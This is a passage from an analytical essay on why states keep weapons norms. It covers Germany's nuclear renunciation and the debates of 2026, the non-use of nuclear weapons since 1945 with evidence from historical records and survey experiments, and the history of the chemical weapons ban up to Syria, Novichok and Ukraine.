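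Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a February 2026 podcast that he did not want Germany even to think about having its own nuclear weapons, and pointed to the NPT and the Two Plus Four Treaty. But MIA's *Merz rules out German nuclear armament* (2026) reports that he could imagine German aircraft carrying French or British weapons, as they could already carry American ones. His defence minister, Boris Pistorius, thought that talk of a European deterrent sent the wrong signal while Germany still needed the American deterrent.

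On 2 March France and Germany announced a joint nuclear steering group and promised to respect the NPT. The same day Macron said that France would not share the planning or execution of a nuclear strike, or the decision to launch one. Germany would therefore have a smaller role than it has with the American bombs at Büchel.

American conduct gave Germans more reason to worry. On 1 May the United States announced that it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, after Merz had criticized its strategy towards Iran. In June there were reports that it would cancel a sale of Tomahawk missiles for fear of provoking Russia, but in July Merz announced an agreement to buy them.

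Gabriel Heyl argues in *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the law may be less of an obstacle to a German bomb than Merz suggested. Germany could leave the NPT under its withdrawal clause. The 1990 treaty is harder to escape because it has no such clause, but international law allows a state to escape an obligation if the circumstances on which it rested have fundamentally changed. Germany gave up nuclear weapons in 1990 on the understanding that the United States would go on defending Europe. If the Americans stopped, Heyl argues, Germany could ask for release from Article 3 alone and leave the rest of the treaty, including the borders, intact.

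The German parliament's research service disagrees. It found in 2024 that circumstances had not changed objectively, as the law requires, and it was inclined to treat the agreement as a border treaty, to which the doctrine doesn't apply. Heyl replies that American conduct in 2026 is a change in facts, and that a rule protecting borders need not protect every other clause in the same document. The International Court of Justice has accepted the doctrine as part of customary law, but it rejected the doctrine's use in both cases that Heyl cites for this. A German government would have to persuade Russia, among others, that its case was different.

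Adenauer had used the same doctrine with Kennedy in 1961, and Heyl's purpose is rather like that of the politicians who resisted the NPT. The article recommends that Germany establish its right to a bomb and then offer to give up that right again in return for firmer guarantees. It does not recommend building one. In the 1960s a chancellor and several of his ministers made this argument, whereas in 2026 no party in parliament has adopted it. OSW finds support for a German bomb only among some members of the far-right Alternative for Germany.

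In opinion polls, Germans distinguish sharply between a German nuclear deterrent and a European one. In a Körber Foundation survey of November 2025, cited by OSW, 82 per cent of Germans opposed having their own nuclear weapons, and 75 per cent supported efforts to bring Germany under French and British nuclear protection. In the same survey, 62 per cent were sceptical about relying on American nuclear weapons. So most Germans did not reject nuclear deterrence as such, and many who doubted the American guarantee still did not want German weapons to replace it.

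The extent of public opposition to a German bomb is less certain. Rombach reports a YouGov poll from the same year in which only 49 per cent were opposed and 34 per cent were in favour, and another in which 72 per cent were opposed. Opponents were well ahead even in the first poll, but support from a third of respondents is high for something that is supposed to be unthinkable.

### Two scares about American troops

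Adenauer in 1956 and Merz in 2026 both had reason to think that American soldiers might leave, and both turned to France. Adenauer's government discussed making nuclear warheads with the French, whereas Merz's discussed being protected by French ones. Merz publicly ruled out German warheads before anyone had pressed him to build them, and his party agreed, although it had opposed the NPT in the 1960s.

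When the threat from Russia grew and American protection came into doubt, Germany gave up its low defence spending and its reluctance to arm a country at war, but kept its refusal to fight outside an alliance and its ban on German nuclear weapons. Its choice to keep the ban under these conditions is the best evidence that the renunciation is firmly established.

But the two situations differ in ways that made Merz's choice easier. American nuclear weapons were still at Büchel in 2026, and most of the troops were still in the country. A German programme would also have had greater drawbacks than in 1956, because it would have broken two treaties and could have prompted Russia to attack before the weapons were ready. Merz's appeal to those treaties is ambiguous, because an official may cite the law whether he has internalized the rule or would reconsider if lawyers found a legal way around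 the treaties.

The greatest difference may be what France could offer. In 1957 it had no bomb and was looking for partners to share the cost of building one. By 2026 it had maintained an arsenal for more than sixty years, and a German chancellor could seek French nuclear protection without asking for anything Germany had renounced.

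## The non-use of nuclear weapons

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The norm behind this record restrains states that already have nuclear weapons, unlike the German and Japanese decisions not to acquire them. It also differs in origin, because no victor imposed it on a defeated country, and the United States, then the strongest state, spent much of the 1950s trying to stop it from forming.

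Nobody enforced the norm against using nuclear weapons in the way the Allies enforced the Treaty of Versailles, so we can't check whether it survived after inspectors left. We have to ask instead whether anything besides fear of retaliation restrained the nuclear states.

### Where the norm came from

In 1945 hardly anyone in the American government thought the atomic bomb was illegitimate. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other modern explosive. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) reports that 80 per cent of Americans surveyed after the war supported the bombings. As late as 1956, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons once people could get hold of them.

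Radford was wrong, and Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes this largely to people with little military power. A worldwide protest movement campaigned against the weapons, and states without them, which had no other defence against a nuclear attack, pressed for a ban at the United Nations. The Soviet Union also benefited from treating nuclear weapons as different from other weapons while the United States had far more of them. By 1954 most Americans opposed using them first. The norm against using nuclear weapons had already begun to form by the 1960s, when the two superpowers came to share an interest in it because each could destroy the other.

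The economist Thomas Schelling offered a simpler explanation, that two enemies who want to limit a war need a boundary both can recognize without negotiating. "No nuclear weapons" is a much clearer boundary than "only small nuclear weapons". Tannenwald replies that this boundary was not obvious in the 1950s, when American officials denied that it existed. Both can be right, because a simple rule is easier to campaign for.

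The law remains incomplete. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. In 2017, 122 states backed a treaty banning the weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Four American wars

Tannenwald's 1999 study examines four wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons with little fear of nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald searched the records for statements by officials that using the bomb was wrong, or that they were prevented from using it because other people believed it was wrong.

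In 1945 President Truman's advisers assumed, as they always had, that the United States would use the atomic bomb once it was ready. The few people with doubts had to make the case against using it, and their arguments had little influence after years of firebombing raids on cities.

Five years later, in Korea, officials hesitated to use the bomb. The Joint Chiefs had military reasons: bombs were scarce, Europe might need them more, and Korea seemed to offer few good targets. But a State Department officer warned in November 1950 that an atomic attack would damage world opinion far more than a conventional one, even if the military results were identical. When Truman gave the impression later that month that he was actively considering the bomb, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Truman never ordered its use, and later recalled that he could not bring himself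 to have 25 million people killed. Yet the option was still open in April 1951, when his commander in Korea received authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside the country.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to treat the bomb like any other weapon. His National Security Council discussed using it in Korea seven times that spring. On 31 March he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Dulles said world opinion made it impossible to use them at the time. In May the council approved a plan that included atomic attacks on China if the truce talks failed, but a few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms.

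These minutes are the most convincing evidence in the study, because Eisenhower and Dulles resented the taboo and had no reason to exaggerate it in private. They show that other people's beliefs constrained the two men, who did not share them. In the inequality pS + C ≥ G, the chance of detection p is practically 1, since nobody can hide a nuclear attack. The anger of allies and voters belongs in the penalty S, and Eisenhower's internal cost C was apparently close to zero. We can't tell whether the penalty would have stopped him if the talks had failed, so China's decision to settle deserves some of the credit.

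Vietnam is a harder test, because the United States lost that war without using its nuclear weapons. When Senator Barry Goldwater and others proposed using them there during the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson reminded voters that no country had used a nuclear weapon for nineteen years. His secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, often said later that he had advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first. Unredacted's *Seven Decades after Hiroshima, Is There Still a Nuclear Taboo* (2015) describes an exception to this advice for massive Chinese or Soviet attacks on American forces abroad. McNamara may have remembered his position as more absolute than it was.

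Documents from the time are more reliable. A memo to the national security adviser in September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to create a wasteland in North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, which the writer called "virtually unthinkable". Early in 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study whether nuclear weapons could help besieged marines at Khe Sanh. Washington quickly shut it down for fear that the press would find out.

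In 1965, the physicist Samuel Cohen told State Department planners about hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to propel conventional ones, so the target would suffer only conventional damage. The planners rejected them all, even one whose nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, whatever its effects and wherever it exploded.

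Richard Nixon was more like Eisenhower. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few aides planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the war that October. Tannenwald suspects Nixon would have used small nuclear weapons if he could have done so secretly, the way he bombed Cambodia.

The norm seems to have become more deeply held by the Gulf War of 1991. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones, though his officials let Iraq think he might. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of the nuclear option that "we just don't do things like that". Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Secretary Richard Cheney that they should not even think about it. But Cheney had asked about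 the option, and a staff study described in Powell's memoirs found that crippling one armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. The United States could also win without them, so this war tested the norm much less than Vietnam had.

Tannenwald also notes that the focus on avoiding nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War may have made other kinds of destruction easier to accept. The coalition wrecked Iraq's power and water systems, and many civilians later died of disease and shortages.

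### Fear, usefulness and habit

Deterrence probably explains why nuclear states have not used the weapons on one another, but it explains less about why they have not used them in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan.

A country without nuclear weapons may still be protected by a nuclear-armed friend. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, point out that deterrence depends both on how terrible retaliation would be and on how likely it seems. In Vietnam, Soviet nuclear retaliation would have been terrible but seemed unlikely. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear response had mattered very little. Officials were more worried that China would send its army, as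 it had in Korea, and that the United States would then need nuclear weapons to defeat it.

Another explanation is that the weapons were not useful. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a 1966 report to the US government by Freeman Dyson and other scientists, found that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam. Bundy disagreed because small bombs could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields.

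Tannenwald argues that the norm influenced such judgements. In Korea, officers who wanted to use the bomb found plenty of targets, while those who opposed it found none. American troops were also unprepared for nuclear fighting, partly because Truman had been reluctant to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Her argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can attribute almost any military objection to an earlier taboo.

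The political scientists T. V. Paul and Scott Sagan accept that leaders felt restrained but call the restraint a tradition rather than a taboo. They think leaders habitually treat nuclear weapons as different and expect that breaking the habit would harm their country's reputation and encourage others to use the bomb. Harald Müller insists that a taboo allows no exceptions. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reply that people have a taboo against killing but still allow it in self-defence. Tannenwald answers that leaders themselves used the word "taboo", and that believing in a taboo affects what they do.

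The two accounts differ partly in wording, but they also make different predictions. Leaders who hold back to avoid setting a precedent have much less reason to do so once another state has set it, while leaders who think nuclear weapons are abhorrent would still refuse to use them. Tannenwald finds little concern about precedent in the records of the 1950s, which counts against the tradition account for those years. That account fits better by 1991, when Powell told Cheney that they were not going to let "that genie loose". His remark sounds at least as much like a worry about precedent as a moral objection.

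### What the public would support

Historians can study only the few occasions on which leaders considered using nuclear weapons. Since about 2010, political scientists have also used survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups of people read different versions of an imaginary crisis.

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans whether they would prefer a conventional or a nuclear strike on a hypothetical laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. Respondents were given different odds that each strike would destroy the laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Those who opposed the nuclear strike seemed mostly afraid of setting a precedent.

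In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test that resembled Truman's choice in 1945. In their scenario, the United States is fighting Iran and can either continue a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in another. About 60 per cent of the Americans surveyed approved of the bombing in each version.

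*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024, and varied the number of soldiers expected to die in the ground war from 100 to 40,000. Opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as the number rose, but support for the larger strike was significant even at 100 expected deaths. Respondents also found the bomb that would kill 100,000 people more acceptable when they saw it next to the one that would kill 2 million.

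These studies ask people about their own government. In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, Schwartz (2024) asks whether people would condemn a foreign one, which matters because American leaders often feared that using nuclear weapons would lose them allies. In June 2021 Schwartz described to about 800 Americans a nuclear strike on an Islamic State weapons laboratory that killed 1,000 civilians. Among those told that the United States had carried it out, 53.8 per cent approved, compared with 54.3 per cent for France, about 44 per cent for Pakistan and about 40 per cent for Russia. In a similar survey, over 650 Indians were no less willing to approve of an American strike than an Indian one. Schwartz had expected people to judge their allies more harshly than their own country.

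None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons. Russians who consider a war with NATO have to think about retaliation, and they are more reluctant to approve of nuclear use. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarizes a 2025 study by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, who ran an experiment on a representative sample of Russians. Approval for using nuclear weapons against NATO had not changed significantly since before the invasion of Ukraine, despite years of nuclear threats from Moscow. Smetana and Onderco think two effects may have cancelled out, since Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear war but also more afraid of NATO's response. The steady level of approval is therefore weak evidence that the norm against using nuclear weapons has held.

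### Why the surveys disagree

People answer general questions about nuclear weapons very differently from questions about specific scenarios. In a representative Italian survey from 2025, 81 per cent of respondents said that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use. *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) argues that the answers differ because ordinary surveys capture considered opinions, while scenarios capture emotional reactions.

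Emotion may well play a part, but a simpler explanation is that the two questions differ in what people must give up. Someone who tells a pollster that nuclear weapons are always wrong gives up nothing. In the Iran scenario, the same person would have to let 20,000 soldiers die for that principle. Answers to the general question show that C is above zero, while answers to the scenario show whether C exceeds a particular G. Many people could sincerely give both answers. Italians may also differ from Americans, so comparing these surveys cannot show exactly how much the question matters.

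Measured support also depends on the alternatives people are given. Schwartz put the Iran scenario to about 900 Americans, and 53.7 per cent of those who read about an American strike said they would approve if their government went ahead. Only 40.1 per cent preferred the strike to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to bringing the troops home. Schwartz considers the first figure the most useful, because governments care more about how people react to a decision than about what they would have chosen. That is reasonable for predicting protests, but the lower figures are better evidence of what people believe, since some of those who approve may be backing their government because it is at war.

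People who support a strike may do so on moral grounds. In the Islamic State experiment, 89 per cent of those who thought the attack ethical approved of it, compared with 17 per cent of those who thought it unethical. Many supporters apparently felt that protecting their own side was right. This may be why moral arguments against a strike have little effect. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino found in 2025 that warning people that other states might follow the American example reduced support much more than legal and moral arguments did. The warning still reduced support after respondents had read the counterarguments.

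### Whether leaders are different

These surveys measure public opinion, but the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The norm may exist mainly among presidents, diplomats and military planners, who know more about the weapons and have spent their careers in institutions that treat them as a last resort. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, partly out of concern for their country's reputation.

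Schwartz answers with an analysis of 162 experiments that researchers had run on both elites and the public. In over 98 per cent of them, a change in the scenario moved both groups' views in the same direction. But the groups can still differ greatly in their level of support. For example, if half the public and a tenth of officials support a strike, putting more soldiers at risk may raise support in both groups while leaving officials far more opposed.

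A 2025 study of British members of parliament and of British and American government employees tests the reply more directly. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* describes its three scenarios, in which the level of public support for a nuclear strike varied. In the first, an Iranian chemical attack, participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more likely to endorse one and to think their country would launch one. In the second, a North Korean nuclear attack, public support influenced British government employees but had no significant effect on their American counterparts or on members of parliament. In the third, a conflict between India and Pakistan, all groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public supported them.

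The Iran result is evidence against the idea that a taboo among officials would hold whatever the public thought, because anyone who considered nuclear use unthinkable should not have changed their mind after reading an opinion poll. But we cannot infer from the poll's effect how many officials supported a strike to begin with, and few of the participants would ever advise a president on one. The study is stronger evidence that officials' restraint depends partly on the public's than that officials have little restraint of their own.

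The historical cases support the same conclusion. Eisenhower and Nixon held back partly because they expected a public outcry, and that expectation helped make the norm work. If Schwartz is right that allied publics would be fairly tolerant of nuclear use, leaders have been overestimating S and could discover their mistake. But they might not be overestimating it, because other experiments have found that support for nuclear use falls when people read vivid descriptions of what an attack does to civilians, and after a real attack people would see pictures of it.

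### Which tests of internalization it passes

The norm has held better than most when leaders were tempted to break it. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although luck helped in Korea and fear of a wider war helped in both. In records of private deliberations, several of Johnson's advisers and some of Bush's talked as if they had internalized the rule, whereas Eisenhower and Nixon treated it as a political obstacle. Almost all of this evidence is American. Much less is known about what Soviet, Chinese or Pakistani leaders said in private, and they had less reason to worry about voters.

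Since 1945, states have come closest to violating the norm by threatening to use nuclear weapons, and the way leaders justify these threats suggests that they recognize the norm. Vladimir Putin has said that Russia would use nuclear weapons to protect the existence of the Russian state, which is close to the exception the World Court left open. In November 2022 China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the threat or use of nuclear weapons. His statement is stronger evidence of the norm than American condemnation because Russia was China's partner. No one knows how governments and citizens would react to an actual attack, but Schwartz's results suggest that their reaction would depend a good deal on who carried it out.

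Under the strictest test, an act is taboo only if people find it unthinkable. Half of the public approved of using nuclear weapons in the scenarios, which suggests that Americans in general have no such taboo. They have a weaker norm, which many would set aside to save their own soldiers.

Smaller and more accurate bombs may be a greater temptation than anything in the historical cases. The newest American model can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons of force, about a fiftieth that of the Hiroshima bomb. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that precise weapons could reduce the deaths from an American strike on China's missile silos from over 3 million to as few as 700. If people object to nuclear weapons mainly because they kill civilians, such weapons will weaken the norm. But the planners Cohen addressed in 1965 objected to the nuclear explosion itself, and in an earlier survey by Smetana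 and Onderco, Russians would not support even a demonstration blast in an unpopulated area. The Russians may have been thinking of how NATO would respond, but the planners had no such reason to reject a weapon that would do only conventional damage.

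## The ban on chemical weapons

More than half a dozen governments have used chemical weapons since the first international declaration against them, so the chemical ban is a good case for studying what happens to a norm when states break it. Unlike the nuclear norm, the ban also has inspectors and a treaty that almost every state has joined.

Chemical weapons injure by poisoning. Chlorine damages the lungs, mustard gas blisters the skin and eyes, and nerve agents such as sarin can stop a person's breathing within minutes.

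### From The Hague to Ethiopia

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't expect it to matter. The ban applied only in wars among the states that had signed it, and lapsed if any other state joined in.

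On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Because the gas came from cylinders rather than shells, Germany could argue that it had kept to the letter of the declaration. It also attacked the reasoning behind the ban, saying that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too, and by the end of the war gas had killed roughly 90,000 people.

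The Treaty of Versailles then banned gas for Germany. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on any first use of gas, although a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating it like other weapons and forbidding its use only against cities. According to Price and Tannenwald, the delegates again thought they were agreeing to very little, because they saw the clause as repeating earlier bans and states could still prepare for chemical war. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

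The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not making or storing them, and it had no inspectors or penalties. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined with reservations that lifted the ban against states outside the protocol and against any enemy that used gas first. They had therefore promised only not to use these weapons first against other parties to the protocol. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975. Senator David Reed told his colleagues that the ban would make American soldiers stab and machine-gun their opponents instead of blinding them for an hour.

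Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the protocol when Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and villages in December 1935. The League of Nations had already imposed limited sanctions over the invasion, but it added none over the gas and lifted the existing ones the following July. Italy denied some of the attacks, excused others as reprisals, and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Its defence ministry did not fully acknowledge the attacks until 1996.

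### The war in Europe

After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, many people expected it in the next European war, and the British government issued tens of millions of masks. Yet neither side made gas a regular weapon on European battlefields between 1939 and 1945. Japan, however, used gas repeatedly in China, which could not reply in kind. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, so revulsion against gas among its leaders cannot explain why the German army held back.

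Price and Tannenwald find that historians nearly agree on three causes. Each side warned the other that it would retaliate. Governments and their publics abhorred gas, and the protocol gave that feeling some legal weight. The armed forces were also not ready to use gas.

Fear of retaliation mattered. Germany had produced thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not have, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had discovered it too. Private records also show that at least one Allied leader, Winston Churchill, had no moral objection to using gas. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, he asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of using it on Germany and called it absurd to consider morality. They advised against it, mainly on military grounds. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors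 at the same time". Like Eisenhower in 1953, he treated the norm as an obstacle created by other people's beliefs.

Price and Tannenwald object that fear of retaliation explains less than it seems to, since both sides bombed cities and sank merchant ships although each knew the other could do the same. They argue that gas was different because two decades of treaties and speeches had marked its use as a threshold, so governments expected that crossing it would change the war. They attribute the lack of preparation for gas warfare to legal and moral opposition, which kept gas from becoming standard equipment, while the political scientist Jeffrey Legro points to the armies' own cultures.

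The Pacific war supports their argument more than the European war does. The United States firebombed Tokyo but did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, even though gas would have been very effective there and Japan could do little to retaliate.

### Where the stigma came from

Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia and the best-known historian of the chemical taboo, argues that the stigma owes more to politics and accident than to anything about the weapons themselves. One accident was the 1899 declaration. Price and Tannenwald think later conferences would probably not have agreed on a ban without it, because the delegates could not have told themselves that they were only repeating an old rule.

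Another accident was an advertising campaign that backfired. After 1918, chemical companies in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the army departments responsible for gas wanted to survive budget cuts. Both wildly exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, even though gas was the easiest of the new offensive weapons to defend against. Opponents of gas were spreading the same frightening descriptions, so hardly anyone contradicted them, and the public concluded that governments should ban the weapon.

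Non-use then reinforced itself, because the longer armies left gas unused, the stranger using it seemed. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a radio interview, Price says that people never got used to images of civilians choking on gas as they did to images of civilians killed by bombs.

This explanation is convincing about timing and about why gas became much more disreputable than weapons such as the flamethrower. But hostility to poison is far older than the Hague conference. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed to ban poisoned bullets in 1675, and the Union army's code in the American Civil War forbade the use of poison altogether. This old prejudice made all the treaties easier to agree on, though accidents may have decided which ones passed.

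The main alternative explanation is that states gave up gas because it was not much use. Wind can blow it back, and trained troops with masks and protective suits can keep fighting. Price and Tannenwald reply that military staffs have often assessed it favourably. The record of actual use is hard to interpret because each explanation predicts the same victims. Ethiopians, Chinese, Iranians, Kurds and Syrian rebels all lacked good protection and could not easily retaliate, and the attackers or the great powers regarded them as outside the civilized world.

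To separate the explanations, we need cases in which a strong state faced an unprotected enemy that couldn't retaliate, and still did not use lethal gas. Price and Tannenwald list several, including the French war in Indochina and the American war in Vietnam. Vietnam is the most informative because the United States used thousands of tons of CS, a tear gas, there, often to drive people out of tunnels. American officials said the Geneva Protocol did not cover CS. Lethal gas would presumably have worked in the same tunnels, and the United States had plenty but used none. Poor military value cannot explain that restraint, but either the norm or a fear of foreign and domestic opinion could.

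### Iraq

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and from 1983 it used mustard gas to stop Iranian counterattacks. In March 1984 a United Nations team confirmed that mustard gas and tabun had been used against Iran. Tabun was the first nerve agent ever used in battle. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month but did not name Iraq until 1986. It never imposed sanctions on Iraq for the attacks.

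Most powerful governments feared an Iranian victory more than they minded Iraq's use of gas. The United States restored diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984 and gave it intelligence about Iranian positions. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make chemical weapons on its territory, but its companies supplied much of the equipment for Iraq's plants. In 1985 about fifteen Western countries began to coordinate export controls on the relevant chemicals, but this came too late to make much difference to Iraq.

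Iraq then used the weapons against its own citizens. On 16 March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed up to 5,000 people. American officials at first suggested that Iran shared the blame. The Senate voted for sanctions that September, but the bill never became law. Representatives of 149 states met in Paris in January 1989 to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol, but their declaration did not mention Iraq.

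Iraq respected the norm more in its statements than in its conduct. Price and Tannenwald note that it did not admit using chemical weapons until the last year of the war. Even then, it said it supported the general ban and claimed an exception for defending its territory. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that views differed because they were living on "a civilized continent". Iraq did not argue, as Germany had in 1915, that there was nothing especially wrong with gas.

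### The Convention and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making, storing and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them. States cannot reserve a right to use them in retaliation. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, so chlorine is lawful for treating water but not for filling bombs. The convention allows police to use tear gas against rioters but bans its use as a "method of warfare", closing the loophole the United States had relied on to use it in Vietnam.

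Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also routinely visit civilian chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in the suspect's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's council can stop it. No member made such a demand in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments did not want to reveal their intelligence or face such a demand themselves.

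Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical munition, a sarin rocket, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, sixteen years late. This was disarmament on a huge scale, but it is weaker evidence of conviction than the tonnage suggests. Both countries kept nuclear weapons. In 1985, years before the Convention, the American Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stock, although it also approved new chemical weapons to replace some of it. The gain from keeping the old stock, G in the inequality pS + C ≥ G, was therefore small.

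The Convention has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Price and Tannenwald point out that Arab critics of the treaty objected mainly to Israel's nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. These critics demanded that the ban cover more weapons, and few defended using gas.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, and killed many hundreds of people. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that more than 100,000 people had already been killed or wounded in Syria's civil war without bringing outside powers into it. The gas attack nearly brought them in, as President Barack Obama threatened to strike. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. It declared about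 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

Price wrote that October that the attack was strengthening the taboo, since both sides in Syria denied responsibility and the outcry had pushed Syria into joining the treaty. Later attacks made that judgement harder to defend. Government forces dropped chlorine on rebel areas from 2014, and in April 2017 they killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin that Syria was no longer supposed to have. In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin research group, counted 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed nearly all of them to the government.

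Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and in November 2017 it vetoed an extension for the investigators who had been identifying the perpetrators. OPCW members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting to let the organization identify perpetrators itself. The resulting team has blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks and Islamic State for one. Its fifth report, on an attack in Kafr Zeita, came out in early 2026. The United States also struck Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. Chemical attacks became rare after the second strike, but by then the government had won back most of the country and had less need of them.

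Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and his successors let inspectors look for chemical weapons he had kept. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed a cache that Assad had never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Inspectors had reported on Syria's disarmament every month since 2013 and had repeatedly said that its declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the bombs without the government's cooperation.

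CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syria was also preparing a first court hearing for people suspected of involvement in the programme. Iraq had also prosecuted an official from its former government. It joined the Convention in 2009, and the next year it hanged Ali Hassan al-Majid, whom an Iraqi court had sentenced to death for the gas attack on Halabja. In both countries, opponents replaced the rulers who had used the gas, and those rulers had never come to accept the norm. Many of the opponents had been targets of the attacks. The new governments also wanted sanctions lifted and foreign help, so they may have had more than one motive for cooperating.

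### Novichok

In March 2018 someone smeared a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance, and Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. Russia denied involvement. The expulsions were evidently not enough to prevent another poisoning, since in August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia from a nerve agent of the same family.

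In November 2019, between the two poisonings, the Convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, which they had never changed before. Russia agreed to the addition even though its government was suspected of using the poison.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Most of the chemical weapons that investigators have confirmed in Ukraine are tear gas. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's council in March that Russian drones drop gas munitions to force soldiers out of their shelters. The gas rarely kills by itself, but it drives soldiers into the open, where gunfire and shells can kill them. Another reason to ban tear gas in war is that soldiers under attack can't tell which gas they are breathing and may reply with something worse. French troops were already using tear-gas grenades in August 1914, eight months before Ypres.

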